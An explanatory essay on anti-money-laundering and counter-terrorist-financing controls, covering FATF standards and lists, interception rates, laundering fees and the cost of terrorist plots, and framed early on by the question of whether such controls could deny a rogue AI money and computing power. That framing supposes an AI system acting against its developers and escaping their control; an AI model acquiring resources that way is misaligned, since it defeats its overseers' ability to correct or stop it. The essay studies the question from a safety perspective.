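# Anti-money-laundering and terrorist-financing controls as resource denial, from criminal networks to rogue AI

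## What does it mean to deny a criminal group money and supplies?

Resource denial means trying to weaken an opponent by keeping money, goods or services from it, rather than by arresting or attacking it. Governments use it against drug traffickers, terrorist organisations and states under sanctions. Its best-known tools are financial. Banks must verify who their customers are and report suspicious payments to the authorities, courts can freeze and confiscate property, and sanctions forbid firms to deal with the people and companies on a government's list. Export controls deny supplies by forbidding the sale of weapons parts or advanced computer chips to certain buyers.

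Private firms do most of the work of cutting criminal groups off from money. A state has no officers in bank branches, so it requires banks to keep out customers such as cartels and fines the banks that fail. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), which reports the findings of an October 2026 meeting of the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime (GCFFC), puts the cost of compliance at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It adds that recorded confiscation remains small and that nobody measures how much crime the system prevents.

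A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions and runs outside their control. It would need computing power and a way to pay for it, so people concerned with AI safety have asked whether controls of this kind could deny it these resources too.

### One drug payment, from cash to a house

Suppose a trafficker has sold cocaine for $400,000 in cash and wants to buy a house. The trafficker can pay couriers and guards and buy the next consignment with unlaundered cash, but the seller of the house and the lawyers expect a bank transfer from someone with a plausible income. Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look lawful so that the criminal can keep and spend them. Textbooks divide it into three stages: placement (getting the cash into the financial system), layering (moving it around to hide its origin) and integration (spending it as apparently lawful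 wealth).

Suppose an associate owns a restaurant and pays the drug cash into its bank account along with the day's takings. When the restaurant opened that account, the bank had to carry out customer checks, known as KYC ("know your customer"), to establish who the customer was, what the business was for, and who the beneficial owner was, meaning the person who ultimately owns or controls a company or account. A notorious trafficker applying in person would fail these checks, but an associate with a clean record and a real restaurant passes. The checks still give the bank an idea of what a restaurant of that size should take in a week. They also depend on the identity being genuine, and participants at the GCFFC meeting warned that criminals now use AI to defeat the identity checks banks rely on when opening accounts.

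If the takings run well above what the bank expects, the bank must file a confidential suspicious transaction report with the country's financial intelligence unit, which compares it with other reports and passes promising cases to investigators. The bank must not warn the customer. The report itself takes nothing from the trafficker, and the payment often goes through as usual. The report is useful only if someone reads it, connects it with other information and acts.

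Next the restaurant sends the money to a second company, perhaps in another country, and records it as a loan repayment. The second company is a shell company, which has no real business and exists to hold money or hide an owner. The control that matters here is again the check on beneficial ownership, because a bank that does not know who the real owner is sees only one firm paying another.

If investigators connect the accounts in time, they can have the money frozen. The owner still legally owns frozen money but can't move or spend it. A freeze is provisional and quick, and it has to be quick because money can leave an account in seconds. The GCFFC findings highlight centres in Hong Kong and Singapore where bank staff and police sit side by side and stop the proceeds of scams before they leave. Governments also freeze assets without a criminal case. Once the United Nations Security Council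 or a national government puts a person on a sanctions list, banks under its rules must block whatever they hold for that person.

The shell company now buys the house. The international standards apply to more than banks. CTIF-CFI's *FATF*, a page by Belgium's financial intelligence unit, includes estate agents, lawyers, accountants and casinos among those with duties. A lawyer who handles the purchase should therefore ask where the money came from. If nobody detects the criminal money before the sale, a court can still confiscate the house. Confiscation permanently transfers property to the state, usually after a conviction, though some legal systems allow a civil case against the property without one.

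The FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets the standards for these controls, describes a British case in its anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019). Britain's National Crime Agency recovered about £6 million in assets, including a luxury hotel and a £100,000 Bentley, from members of an international laundering group. One defendant had won over £2 million in a lottery in 2008 but could not explain how that money had been spent. The investigation uncovered a network that had moved hundreds of millions of pounds through more than 100 bank accounts. That total is not directly comparable with the £6 million recovered, because the same pound may pass through many accounts and be counted each time. Even so, the authorities probably gained more from learning about the network than from recovering the assets.

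### Terrorist financing is the reverse problem

Terrorist financing means providing or collecting money for terrorism, whether the money comes from lawful or criminal sources. Launderers try to make criminal money look lawful, but someone who pays for an attack may use a salary, a bank loan or a donation, which becomes criminal only because of its intended use. Banks usually check where money came from, and in these cases that check finds nothing illegal.

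The sums in terrorist financing are also often small. The FATF estimates that planning the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost $500,000, while Pablo Escobar's Medellín cartel took in $420 million a week in the 1980s. A monitoring system that looks for unusual volumes has a fair chance of detecting the cartel's money but very little chance of detecting the plotters'.

Controls on terrorist money therefore rely more on known names than on payment patterns. Banks check customers and payees against sanctions lists, and investigators who already have a suspect use payment records to find the others. The FATF cites a 2014 case in which Russian authorities disrupted a recruitment and fundraising scheme and froze over 200 electronic wallets, bank cards, mobile phone accounts and foreign bank accounts. It also cites Sweden's conviction in March 2019 of four people who had sent money to the Islamic State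 group. The FATF credits that conviction with preventing a future attack, which is harder to verify than the conviction itself. The contrast between terrorist financing and money laundering is less clear for large organisations, because a group that lives from smuggling or extortion may have to launder its proceeds to pay for violence.

### How the international standards grew

The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989 in response to drug money. The United Nations had estimated the world's drug proceeds at $300 billion for 1987, and a country that tried to trace the money could not follow it past its own border. The task force's 16 members were the summit participants and eight other countries, and its job was to study laundering methods and propose countermeasures.

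A year later the FATF had 40 Recommendations. They ask countries to make money laundering a crime, give the authorities power to confiscate proceeds, impose duties on banks and help with each other's investigations. They are not a treaty, and each country has to write them into its own law. Several duties that now look basic came in gradually. By 1993 nearly all members had made the laundering of drug proceeds a crime. In 1994 banks in 19 member jurisdictions had to report suspicious transactions, but the FATF did not make such reporting a mandatory part of its standards until 1996. It added strong measures to identify beneficial owners in 2003.

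The FATF added terrorist financing to its mandate within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. According to BFSB's *FATF cracks down on terrorist financing* (2001), a notice from the Bahamian financial-services industry, the FATF held an emergency meeting in Washington on 29 and 30 October and issued a set of Special Recommendations. Its president, Clarie Lo, was open about the aim of denying resources, promising that the recommendations would "deny terrorists and their supporters access to the international financial system". The FATF extended its standards to the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in 2012, with Iran and North Korea in mind, and to cryptocurrencies in 2018.

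The Recommendations carry weight because countries are inspected against them. France, Sweden and the United Kingdom volunteered for the first evaluations in September 1991, in which experts from other members examined how far each had put the standards into practice. These mutual evaluations now cover more than 200 jurisdictions, most of which belong to regional sister bodies and not to the FATF.

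For two decades the evaluations mostly examined laws and institutions, and by the third round the weakness of this approach was plain. The FATF concedes that many countries had taken a "tick-box approach". In some, authorities could not use financial intelligence in an investigation; in others, supervisors did not check whether banks were identifying owners correctly. Since 2013 assessors have therefore also rated effectiveness, from low to high, on each of 11 "immediate outcomes". They judge whether a country understands its risks, cooperates with other countries, supervises its banks, ensures that banks carry out their duties, keeps companies from hiding their owners, uses financial intelligence, prosecutes launderers, confiscates proceeds, prosecutes terrorist financiers, keeps terrorists from moving funds, and blocks money for weapons of mass destruction.

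By April 2019 assessors had examined 75 countries on this basis, and 42 got a substantial or high mark for international cooperation. Countries did worse at keeping companies from hiding their owners, where 44% got a low mark, 46% a moderate one, and none a high one. The trafficker's money in the example passed to a shell company in the middle of the laundering chain, so that is where the system is weakest.

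Rich countries have this problem too. The FATF (2026) evaluated the United States after a visit in March 2026. According to *FATF US evaluation 2026*, a note by the offshore finance writer Pycraft (2026), the FATF rated the country's ownership transparency low and placed it in enhanced follow-up, which requires closer reporting.

The 11 outcomes improve on counting laws, but they still measure how well authorities do their work. A country could score well on all of them while its drug trade grew. The FATF defines the overall goal as protecting the financial system and the wider economy, which is different from weakening a cartel. A bank that turns a trafficker away protects itself even if the trafficker finds another bank. The FATF's public language has recently moved closer to denial. At its October 2025 plenary, the meeting of all members, the FATF (2025) spoke of depriving criminals of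 "their ill-gotten gains".

### The grey and black lists

The FATF can list a country but cannot fine it, and it revises its two lists at plenaries each February, June and October. The FATF's *grey list* (2026) covers countries that have serious deficiencies, have committed to fixing them within an agreed time, and are under increased monitoring while they do so. For countries on the black list, officially "High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action", the FATF asks all other countries to apply enhanced checks and, in the worst cases, countermeasures that restrict financial dealings. Neither list is a legal penalty in itself. The pressure comes from governments that write the lists into their rules and from banks that grow wary of listed countries, and the economic costs vary from case to case.

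The FATF's grey list, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), had 22 names in June 2026. On 30 October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to a notice from FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit, carried in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The notice mentions no additions. Eighteen of the June names remain: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. The FATF also put Vietnam on notice for slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's Reuters report, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

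The black list did not change. It consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and the FATF does not ask the same against each.

| Country | What the FATF asks of other countries (October 2026) |
|---|---|
| Iran | Countermeasures, including four specific ones |
| North Korea | Countermeasures |
| Myanmar | Enhanced checks on customers and payments, no countermeasures |

Iran has been under countermeasures since February 2020. According to Rudaw's *Iran to remain on financial blacklist over terrorism financing concerns*, these call on other countries to restrict transactions and business relationships, keep Iranian banks from opening branches and subsidiaries, and prevent new correspondent relationships, in which banks hold accounts with one another to make payments abroad. Humanitarian aid, food, medical supplies and personal remittances should still be treated appropriately.

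Under HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), a British firm must run enhanced checks on any customer established in a black-listed country, and on any transaction where either party is established in one. For a person, "established" means resident, so birth in Iran alone does not trigger the duty. Since 30 June 2026, the automatic duty has applied only to black-listed countries. A grey-listed country can still count as a risk, but the firm has to make that judgement itself.

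### Three ways a control can hurt

Controls of this kind can harm a criminal group by taking its money, making that money more expensive to move, or revealing who its members and helpers are. These effects differ in size and do not always occur together.

Taking money is the effect that governments count, through the value of what they seize and confiscate. It is easy to overrate. Suppose a group earns $1 million a month, the authorities seize 1% of it, and professional launderers charge 10% to process the rest (invented figures, for illustration). The group keeps

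$1,000,000 × 0.99 × 0.90 = $891,000.

The trafficking group loses $109,000, of which $10,000 goes to the state and $99,000 to the launderers. Most of the damage in this case comes from the higher cost of moving money, which confiscation statistics don't include. Delays, theft by intermediaries and cash that nobody dares to deposit would add to the damage. The launderers' fee is a loss to the trafficking group but not to crime as a whole, since other criminals collect it.

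A cartel that loses a tenth of its income is a tenth poorer, but a terrorist plot that needs $10,000 goes ahead unchanged if its backer had $50,000 and loses a tenth of that. The plot fails only when the backer can no longer find $10,000. Taking money therefore has to be nearly complete before it has any effect on small, cheap plots.

Identifying people through their payments has no such threshold, because one payment can connect a known suspect with an unknown one. Much of the benefit of customer checks and suspicious transaction reports comes from these connections. That benefit takes the form of arrests and prosecutions, so the controls are supporting the methods that resource denial is supposed to differ from.

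The effects can also work against each other. Freezing an account cuts off money but alerts the owner to the surveillance, so investigators sometimes leave an account open to follow the money. Banks that drop whole classes of risky customers hinder the criminals among them but can no longer monitor them. The FATF warns against such "de-risking" because customers who move to unregulated services become harder to trace and the risk of illicit payments rises.

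## How much criminal money do anti-money-laundering controls stop?

The usual measure of success is the interception rate, which is the criminal money that authorities seize or confiscate in a given period divided by the estimated criminal proceeds for that period. Every published estimate is small. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) put the worldwide rate at about 0.2% in 2011, and *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024), a review of the American system, found that people were still citing that figure more than a decade later. Europol, the EU's police agency, published a higher figure for Europe in 2016. Pol (2020) gives the lowest estimate in *Anti-money laundering*, and asks in the subtitle whether the controls are "the world's least effective policy experiment". Michael Shearer cites newer official figures for Britain in *Beyond Integrity* (2026), a guest commentary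 for RUSI, a London security think tank.

| Estimate | What it divides | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UNODC, 2011 | Seizures by illicit money flows, worldwide | About 0.2% |
| Europol, 2016 | €1.2 billion a year confiscated by €110 billion in proceeds, EU, 2010–14 | 1.1% |
| Pol, 2020 | About $3 billion recovered by about $3 trillion in proceeds, worldwide | 0.1% |
| National Crime Agency figures, 2024–25 | £360 million denied to suspects by at least £200 billion laundered, UK | Under 0.2% |

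The British estimate is the roughest in the table. The National Crime Agency says only that there is a "realistic possibility" that laundering affecting the UK runs to hundreds of billions of pounds a year, which is counted in the table as at least £200 billion. Much of that money may come from crimes committed in other countries.

EU member states froze €2.4 billion a year, or 2.2% of estimated criminal proceeds, and ultimately confiscated half as much, according to figures they gave Europol. Only 21 of the 28 states supplied figures, so the totals may be too low. Wahl's *Commission Assesses EU's Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime* says the European Commission reported rates of about 2% and 1% in 2020, but the Commission took them from Europol, so they don't confirm the earlier result.

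Pol combined countries' own estimates of criminal proceeds with policing data. *"Almost Completely Ineffective" Money Laundering Regulations*, an interview in ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, describes this approach. Pol admits that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings cannot be definitive.

### The cost of compliance

Pol also estimates that banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, a hundred times what authorities recover, in a passage quoted in *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Judge and Kashyap cite a similar figure from a survey by LexisNexis, a company that sells compliance services, which put the worldwide cost at $274 billion in 2022, up from $214 billion in 2020. For Britain, Shearer cites an estimate that financial firms spent £38.3 billion on compliance in 2024, about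 106 times what the authorities denied to suspects.

The controls also harm some customers. Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes a retiree whose bank closed her account after someone using her identity deposited a $10,000 cheque. She could not receive her social security payments, and no other bank in the state would take her. She needed 16 months and a volunteer lawyer to clear her name with the bank.

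The controls exist to reduce crime, and the amount of money confiscated is a poor guide to how much crime they prevent. A ratio of a hundred to one therefore doesn't show that they have failed, though it would if their purpose were to raise money.

### Why nobody knows the rate

Most of the gap between the UNODC and Europol figures comes from the denominator. According to Europol's survey, confiscations equalled 0.009% of the EU's GDP. UNODC estimated criminal proceeds at 3.6% of world GDP. If crime made up the same share of the European economy, the interception rate would be

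0.009% ÷ 3.6% = 0.25%.

The same confiscations therefore give a rate of 1.1% or 0.25%, depending on whose estimate of criminal proceeds one uses.

Estimates of criminal proceeds are also old, even when recently published. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026), a book review by a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives the standing estimate of illicit finance as 2–5% of world GDP. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny trace that range to a 1998 speech to the FATF by Michel Camdessus, then head of the IMF. They also cite a 2025 estimate from the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, which puts criminal proceeds at $3.6 trillion, or 3.6% of world GDP, and laundered money at 2.7%. UNODC published the same two percentages in 2011, so the newer estimate probably applies the old ratios to a larger world economy.

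Even for a better count, researchers would have to decide which money to include. Gross proceeds are much larger than profits, because a trafficker has to pay for the drugs, the transport and the staff. The amount laundered is smaller still. Street dealers spend much of their income in cash on food and rent, so bank controls cannot intercept that money, yet it counts in the denominator. Europol's conclusion that 98.9% of criminal profits "remain at the disposal of criminals" is too strong, because criminals have spent a good part of the money by the end of the year.

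The numerator has a different weakness because it includes seizures the controls did not produce. Police who find a suitcase of cash during a drug raid add to the total, though no bank was involved. Judge and Kashyap add that even seizures the controls did produce are hard to interpret. Authorities may seize a lot because the controls work or because there is a lot of criminal money, and they may seize little because the controls have deterred crime. Suppose controls put half of all traffickers out of business and police kept seizing 0.2% of what the others earned. The interception rate would still be 0.2%, even though crime had halved.

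Pol defends the rate as "a useful proxy indicator" for whether the controls disrupt crime. The rate does show that authorities confiscate only a small part of criminal income. Even if Europol's estimate of that income were five times too high, the EU would be confiscating only about 5.5% of the true amount. But the rate doesn't measure whether the controls make crime less profitable in other ways.

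### What it costs to move drug money

The main reply to Pol's argument is that the controls act as a tax on crime because criminals have to pay launderers, and seizure statistics don't count those fees.

Some of the best evidence on the size of this tax comes from the Netherlands. In six investigations between 2003 and 2011, Dutch police seized the financial records of Colombian groups that carried cocaine earnings to South America as cash. The surviving records cover 45 months, some of them overlapping, in which the groups took in more than €316 million and shipped more than €277 million. Couriers carried about €300,000 each on average, nearly always in €500 notes.

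According to the records, changing small notes into large ones cost about 3%, or €9,000 on a load of €300,000. The courier earned about €6,000, and the air ticket cost €1,200–2,430. Such expenses came to 4.4–9.2% of the money shipped, depending on the group. The trafficker paid more, because the broker who arranged the shipment also had to pay a coordinator in the Netherlands, make a profit and compensate the trafficker for any cash the authorities seized. The full price was probably 10–15%, or €30,000–45,000 per load, and rates as high as 17% appear in some contracts. Dutch banks charged a legitimate business about 0.1%, or €300, for the same transfer.

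Suppose a trafficking group earns $10 million and has to send all of it home. With an interception rate of 0.1%, the state takes

$10,000,000 × 0.001 = $10,000.

At a fee of 10–15%, moving the money costs

$10,000,000 × 0.10 = $1,000,000 to $10,000,000 × 0.15 = $1,500,000.

The group loses at least a hundred times as much to the fee as to seizures.

There are several reasons to discount that result. Six cases are a small sample, and all came to light because the police caught the people involved. The route was also unusually difficult, because the Netherlands and Colombia traded little with each other, which left few genuine payments to hide drug money among. An undercover American agent reported a going rate of 5–10% for a large cocaine operation, and Shearer cites recent research that found median fees of 8–9% for professional launderers. The calculation also assumes the group must move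 everything it earns. If it spends half its income locally in cash, the fee falls to $500,000–750,000.

Bank controls also account for only part of the difference between 0.1% and 15%. Cocaine is illegal, so a trafficker would have reason to hide the money from the police even if banks asked no questions, and some of the fee pays for that secrecy.

Much of the fee stays with other criminals, and a little goes to airlines. The part that covers seized cash goes to the state, and in these cases it could be large. In two weeks, one group lost two of its nine couriers and 22% of the cash it was trying to ship (€904,000 of €4.07 million). Another lost about 15% of the cash it sent on 22 trips. These rates are far higher than any estimate for crime in general, partly because they come from groups the police were already investigating.

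The price of laundering seems to have risen little, which is more telling. A Colombian who had helped to finance cocaine shipments told Dutch police that his cartel paid 13–14% to bring money home from Europe in 1998. That was before governments tightened their rules after September 2001 and before the FATF began to grade effectiveness. The later figures, 10–15% in the Dutch records and 8–9% in the recent research, are for different routes and services, so they don't form a proper series. But if each new layer of rules had made laundering harder, the price would probably have gone up, and there is no sign that it did.

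Nazzari and Reuter (2025) review the literature in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* and reach the same conclusion, finding no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. The high price of laundering is therefore a better argument for having some controls than for those governments have added since the 1990s.

### What happens when a country tightens its controls?

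If the controls reduce the profits of crime enough to matter, crime should fall in countries that strengthen them. Simple comparisons between countries can't test this, because rich countries tend to have both better controls and less crime. Fracassi and colleagues got around this problem by using the timetable of the FATF's inspections.

A FATF evaluation works almost like a randomly timed push to tighten controls. The FATF evaluates each country about once a decade and fixes the order at the start of each round, mostly following the previous round's order, so a country's turn has little to do with its economy or crime at the time. Governments also make most of their improvements around the time of an evaluation. On a scale from 1 to 4, average compliance rose by 0.34 to 0.44 points in the three years after an evaluation report, and by 0.07 points in the roughly seven years between assessments.

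The researchers matched each country under evaluation with five others that were not being evaluated at the time but had similar income, population and earlier compliance. They then compared how the two groups changed from two years before the evaluation report to four years after it.

In the latest version of their paper, Fracassi and colleagues report that evaluations increased the number of detected money laundering cases by 37% (31% in a 2025 draft). They found no measurable effect on fraud, drug trafficking or human trafficking. The outcomes listed in the 2025 draft include the street prices of heroin and cocaine, overdose deaths, drug treatment, and convictions for human trafficking.

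The rise in laundering cases is weaker evidence of success than it looks. FATF inspectors grade governments partly on how they prosecute launderers, so governments have a reason to bring more cases when an evaluation is due. According to the paper, the increase may reflect pressure from the FATF rather than better detection by banks.

They also caution that finding no effect on other crimes does not prove there is none, because crime data are noisy and four years may be too short for new rules to change how criminals behave. Better controls might deter some crimes while exposing others, leaving the recorded total unchanged. This could explain the result for fraud cases, but not for overdose deaths or cocaine prices, which don't rise just because the police get better at finding crime. Criminals might also take their business to a country with weaker rules.

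Drug prices, however, are a crude measure of laundering costs, as the Dutch figures show. Suppose a kilogram of cocaine sells wholesale for €25,000 at 80% purity. Diluted to a street purity of 25%, it becomes 3.2 kilograms, which sell for €160,000 at €50 a gram. A laundering fee of 15% on the wholesale price is €3,750, or 2.3% of the street value. If tighter controls raised the fee from 10% to 15%, the street price would need to rise by only about 0.8% to cover the increase, which is too small a change to detect in any international price data. Controls could therefore cost an importer a lot of money without noticeably raising the price for users, in which case they would have little effect on how much cocaine people buy.

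The study did find effects on the legal economy. Trade between an evaluated country and its partners fell by about 4%, and foreign direct investment rose by 8%. According to the latest version, the fall in trade was concentrated in goods that launderers often use to move value through false invoices. Some of the lost trade may therefore have been laundering, although the study cannot separate any such effect on criminals from the burden on honest exporters.

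### What investigators get out of it

RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken* quotes Nazzari and Reuter as saying that the anti-money-laundering system's failure to reduce either laundering or the crimes behind it "is uncontested". They blame governments as well as banks. A summary of their review, Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?*, gives the example of the United States, which pressed poorer countries to adopt the full set of controls but left its own lawyers and estate agents largely outside them. Regulators have fined nearly every large American and western European bank for violations, often for conduct involving the board of directors. The fines appear to have either no effect on banks' share prices or a positive one.

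They do credit the system with one benefit, which is helping the police. American evidence shows that suspicious transaction reports often support investigations of drug traffickers and people smugglers by adding detail or corroborating what investigators already know.

Judge and Kashyap give figures on how investigators use bank reports. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed more than 5,000 staff at the six agencies that use the reports most. At every agency, most respondents had used them to start or assist new investigations, and across the agencies 72% had used them in existing ones. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service found that the main suspect had a related report on file in over 83% of the cases they recommended for prosecution.

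The last figure is easy to misread because American institutions file so many reports that many people who handle large sums will appear in them, whether or not a report started the case. Institutions filed 3.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2022, up from 280,000 in 2002 and about 60,000 in 1996. They must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, a threshold that Congress set in 1970 and has never adjusted for inflation. One of the six Dutch investigations began with reports of suspicious transactions at a bank. The others began with an anonymous tip, police intelligence, a bungled robbery and similar leads.

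Judge and Kashyap nevertheless have "no doubt" that the system deters some crime. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that police would take longer and spend more to build cases without it. Nobody has measured how many people the resulting prosecutions deter.

If suspicious transaction reports help to build cases, more reports might lead to more convictions. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) tested this in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, using data from the 28 countries then in the EU. They compared the number of reports per 100,000 inhabitants in each year from 2006 to 2014 with the average number of laundering convictions over the following three years. On average, there were about 231 reports and one conviction per 100,000 people each year.

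At first the two numbers seemed to move together, though with diminishing returns. The pattern followed a power law,

convictions = a × reports^b, with b below 1.

If b were 0.5, a country would need four times as many reports to get twice as many convictions. The relationship survived when the researchers allowed for the size of each country's police force and shadow economy, and when they compared each country only with itself. It disappeared from those within-country comparisons once they also allowed for time. Reports per head rose by almost 240% on average between 2006 and 2014, and convictions rose too, so the two could look related even if neither affected the other.

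The study counts only convictions for money laundering, so it misses reports that help to convict someone of another crime, such as drug trafficking. Nazzari and Reuter describe this kind of help. The study is therefore good evidence that a country shouldn't be judged by how many reports its banks file, but weak evidence that the reports aren't useful.

Extra reports probably add so little because banks file many of them to protect themselves, as Jensen and colleagues discuss. In a model by the economist Előd Takáts, a bank faces a large fine for failing to report a customer who turns out to be a criminal, but no penalty for reporting an innocent one. The bank therefore reports almost everyone who looks odd, which makes the useful reports hard to find. Compliance officers told the researchers that they call reports filed for this reason "defensive reports". In a rough comparison of two countries,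 reports rose and convictions fell in the United States after it introduced a risk-based approach in the 1990s and 2000s, while reports fell and convictions rose in the Netherlands. Earlier researchers attributed the difference to the more cooperative relationship between Dutch banks and regulators.

The reports also often come too late to help seize money. Shearer writes that in fewer than 7% of the cases banks in Britain report, they ask for the authorities' consent before handling the suspect funds. In most of the other cases, the money has already gone before anyone files a report.

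### The American plan to ask less of banks

In April 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects these reports, proposed to change what the government expects of banks. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* summarises the plan. Banks would have more freedom to decide where their risks lie and how much staff and money to devote to each. Regulators would judge a bank's programme more by its results than by its procedures. They could take enforcement action only over serious or systemic failures, and would have to consult FinCEN first. Banking regulators have proposed matching changes to their own rules.

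The plan assumes that banks waste effort on harmless customers because they fear penalties, and that they would concentrate on dangerous customers if they feared penalties less. Takáts's model supports the first assumption. If large fines produce useless reports, smaller or rarer fines should produce fewer of them.

The effect of giving banks more discretion depends on their incentives. Nazzari and Reuter argue that banks have an incentive to report too much and none to reduce laundering, which can be profitable. A bank with more discretion might look harder for drug money, or it might spend less on looking. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and faced over $3 billion in penalties. According to the US Justice Department, the bank had left $18.3 trillion in transactions unmonitored over ten years, while criminal groups laundered hundreds of millions of dollars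 through it. Some analysts say that its programme had looked adequate on paper throughout. Supporters of the reform can cite the case as proof that checking procedures doesn't work, while opponents can point out that the bank let criminal money through when it monitored less.

Judging banks by results also requires measurable results. A GAO report described in The Regulatory Review found that the American agencies fighting illicit finance have no overarching common goal and do not collect the information needed to show whether they are making progress. Unless that changes, a regulator will find it hard to tell a bank that has driven launderers away from one that has stopped looking for them, since both would file fewer reports.

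## Have financial controls starved terrorist groups?

Terrorist groups spend money on attacks, which are usually cheap, and on running their organisations, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more. Financial controls may damage the organisation that recruits and trains attackers even if they cannot make an attack unaffordable, so the two costs should be considered separately.

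### What an attack costs

The attacks of 11 September 2001 were unusually expensive. The *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, by Roth, Greenburg and Wille, who worked for the commission that investigated the attacks, puts the direct cost at $400,000–500,000. About $300,000 of that passed through the hijackers' accounts at American banks. They spent it on flying lessons, travel, rent, food and car insurance, and just before the attacks they returned about $26,000 to a helper in the United Arab Emirates. They were not experts in finance, and their payments left a trail that connected them to one another. But the banks' controls were designed to catch drug money and large frauds, not payments like these.

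Al-Qaeda was raising about $30 million a year at the time. The plot took nearly two years, so even at the higher estimate it used only about

$500,000 ÷ (2 × $30,000,000) = 0.8%

of the organisation's income. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Terror on a Budget*, the commission's staff judged that al-Qaeda could easily have paid for the attack if one of its sources of funds had dried up. Even a 90% loss of income would have left it with $3 million a year.

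Such a loss would still have hurt al-Qaeda badly. Its largest expense was the roughly $20 million a year it paid the Taliban, who sheltered it in Afghanistan. It also ran the camps where it selected and trained the hijackers. Roth and colleagues exclude the camps from the cost of the plot because the camps existed independently of it. Their estimate is therefore a fair measure of what the attack added to al-Qaeda's expenses, but it understates what it takes to produce such attackers.

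Most attacks in Europe have cost far less. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015), by a researcher at Norway's defence research institute, examines the 40 jihadist cells behind the best-documented plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013. It draws on court documents and press reports.

| Estimated cost of the plot | Number of plots |
|---|---|
| Nothing spent before police stopped it | 3 |
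| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100–1,000 | 4 |
| $1,000–10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000–20,000 | 5 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 |
| No estimate possible | 2 |

Three-quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. The figures leave out the plotters' living expenses, and for plots that police broke up, they include only what the cell had already spent. Estimates for the same attack can also differ widely. The Washington Institute's *Follow the Money* (2008) gives about $10,000 for the 2004 Madrid train bombings, while Oftedal gives more than $20,000. The Madrid bombers dealt drugs and traded some for explosives stolen from a mine, which no bank could have seen.

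The cells' income was just as ordinary. In 58% of them, members used their own wages, welfare payments or savings. Theft and robbery helped fund 28% of the cells, and illegal trade in goods such as drugs, cars and forged papers helped fund the same share. Only about a quarter had support from an international network such as al-Qaeda, and Oftedal inferred some of those payments from evidence of training or contact.

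### Why banks miss the money

A bank that tries to pick out a plotter from payments alone faces a problem of numbers. Suppose a country's banks handle 10 million payments a day, and ten of them come from people preparing an attack. Suppose also that software flags nine of those ten and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the rest (invented figures, and generous to the software). Every day it produces about

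10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

false alarms, or roughly 1,100 for each payment that matters. Investigators would then have to look into the private lives of thousands of people who had bought a rail ticket or hired a van.

Lone attackers are even harder to find. In its *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025), the FATF notes that they often use accounts in someone else's name. One in five people arrested for terrorism in Europe is a minor, according to an index the FATF cites, and many of them will depend on somebody else's money. The FATF lists warning signs, such as unexplained cash deposits by someone without a job, but in attacks with racist motives, investigators find most of the useful financial information only after the attack.

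Small sums can still be hard to raise. Oftedal found signs of money trouble in almost a third of the European cases. A member of a Danish cell, sent to Sarajevo to buy weapons, complained in an intercepted phone call that the group needed more money. Some members of a network that planned to bomb the American embassy in Paris could not afford to travel to Afghanistan for training. But plotters also ran short of money before governments had built controls on terrorist financing. The men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, eight years before the FATF took up the issue, lacked the money for a more powerful bomb.

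The controls may have changed who pays for attacks. Of the cells Oftedal studied, none of the five from before 2002 was entirely self-financed. The self-financed share rose to 44% in 2002–07 and 61% in 2008–13, as support from other terrorists declined. Oftedal considers tighter financial controls a likely explanation, but al-Qaeda's loss of its Afghan camps in the same period and the decentralisation of jihadist networks could also explain the change. Most cells with outside backing received cash by hand, often during a meeting or training abroad, so a bank could not have blocked the handover.

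If the controls did push cells to finance themselves, the result was mixed. Ten of the 19 wholly self-financed cells carried out their attacks, compared with four of the 19 that received outside support. Self-financed cells have no payments linking them to known terrorists, and they tend to be small and use simple methods. They also spend less, and none of the three plots that cost over $20,000 was self-financed. The evidence is only suggestive because there are so few cases, but it fits a pattern in which European plots became smaller and harder to discover.

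### Al-Qaeda's donors

An organisation that depends on donors should be easier to starve of money, because a rich sympathiser with a business to protect has a lot to lose from appearing on a sanctions list, and a charity can lose its bank account. Before 2001 al-Qaeda got most of its money through fundraisers and diversions from Islamic charities, mainly in the Gulf. Only some donors knew where their money was going. Contrary to common belief, Osama bin Laden did not fund the group from a personal fortune.

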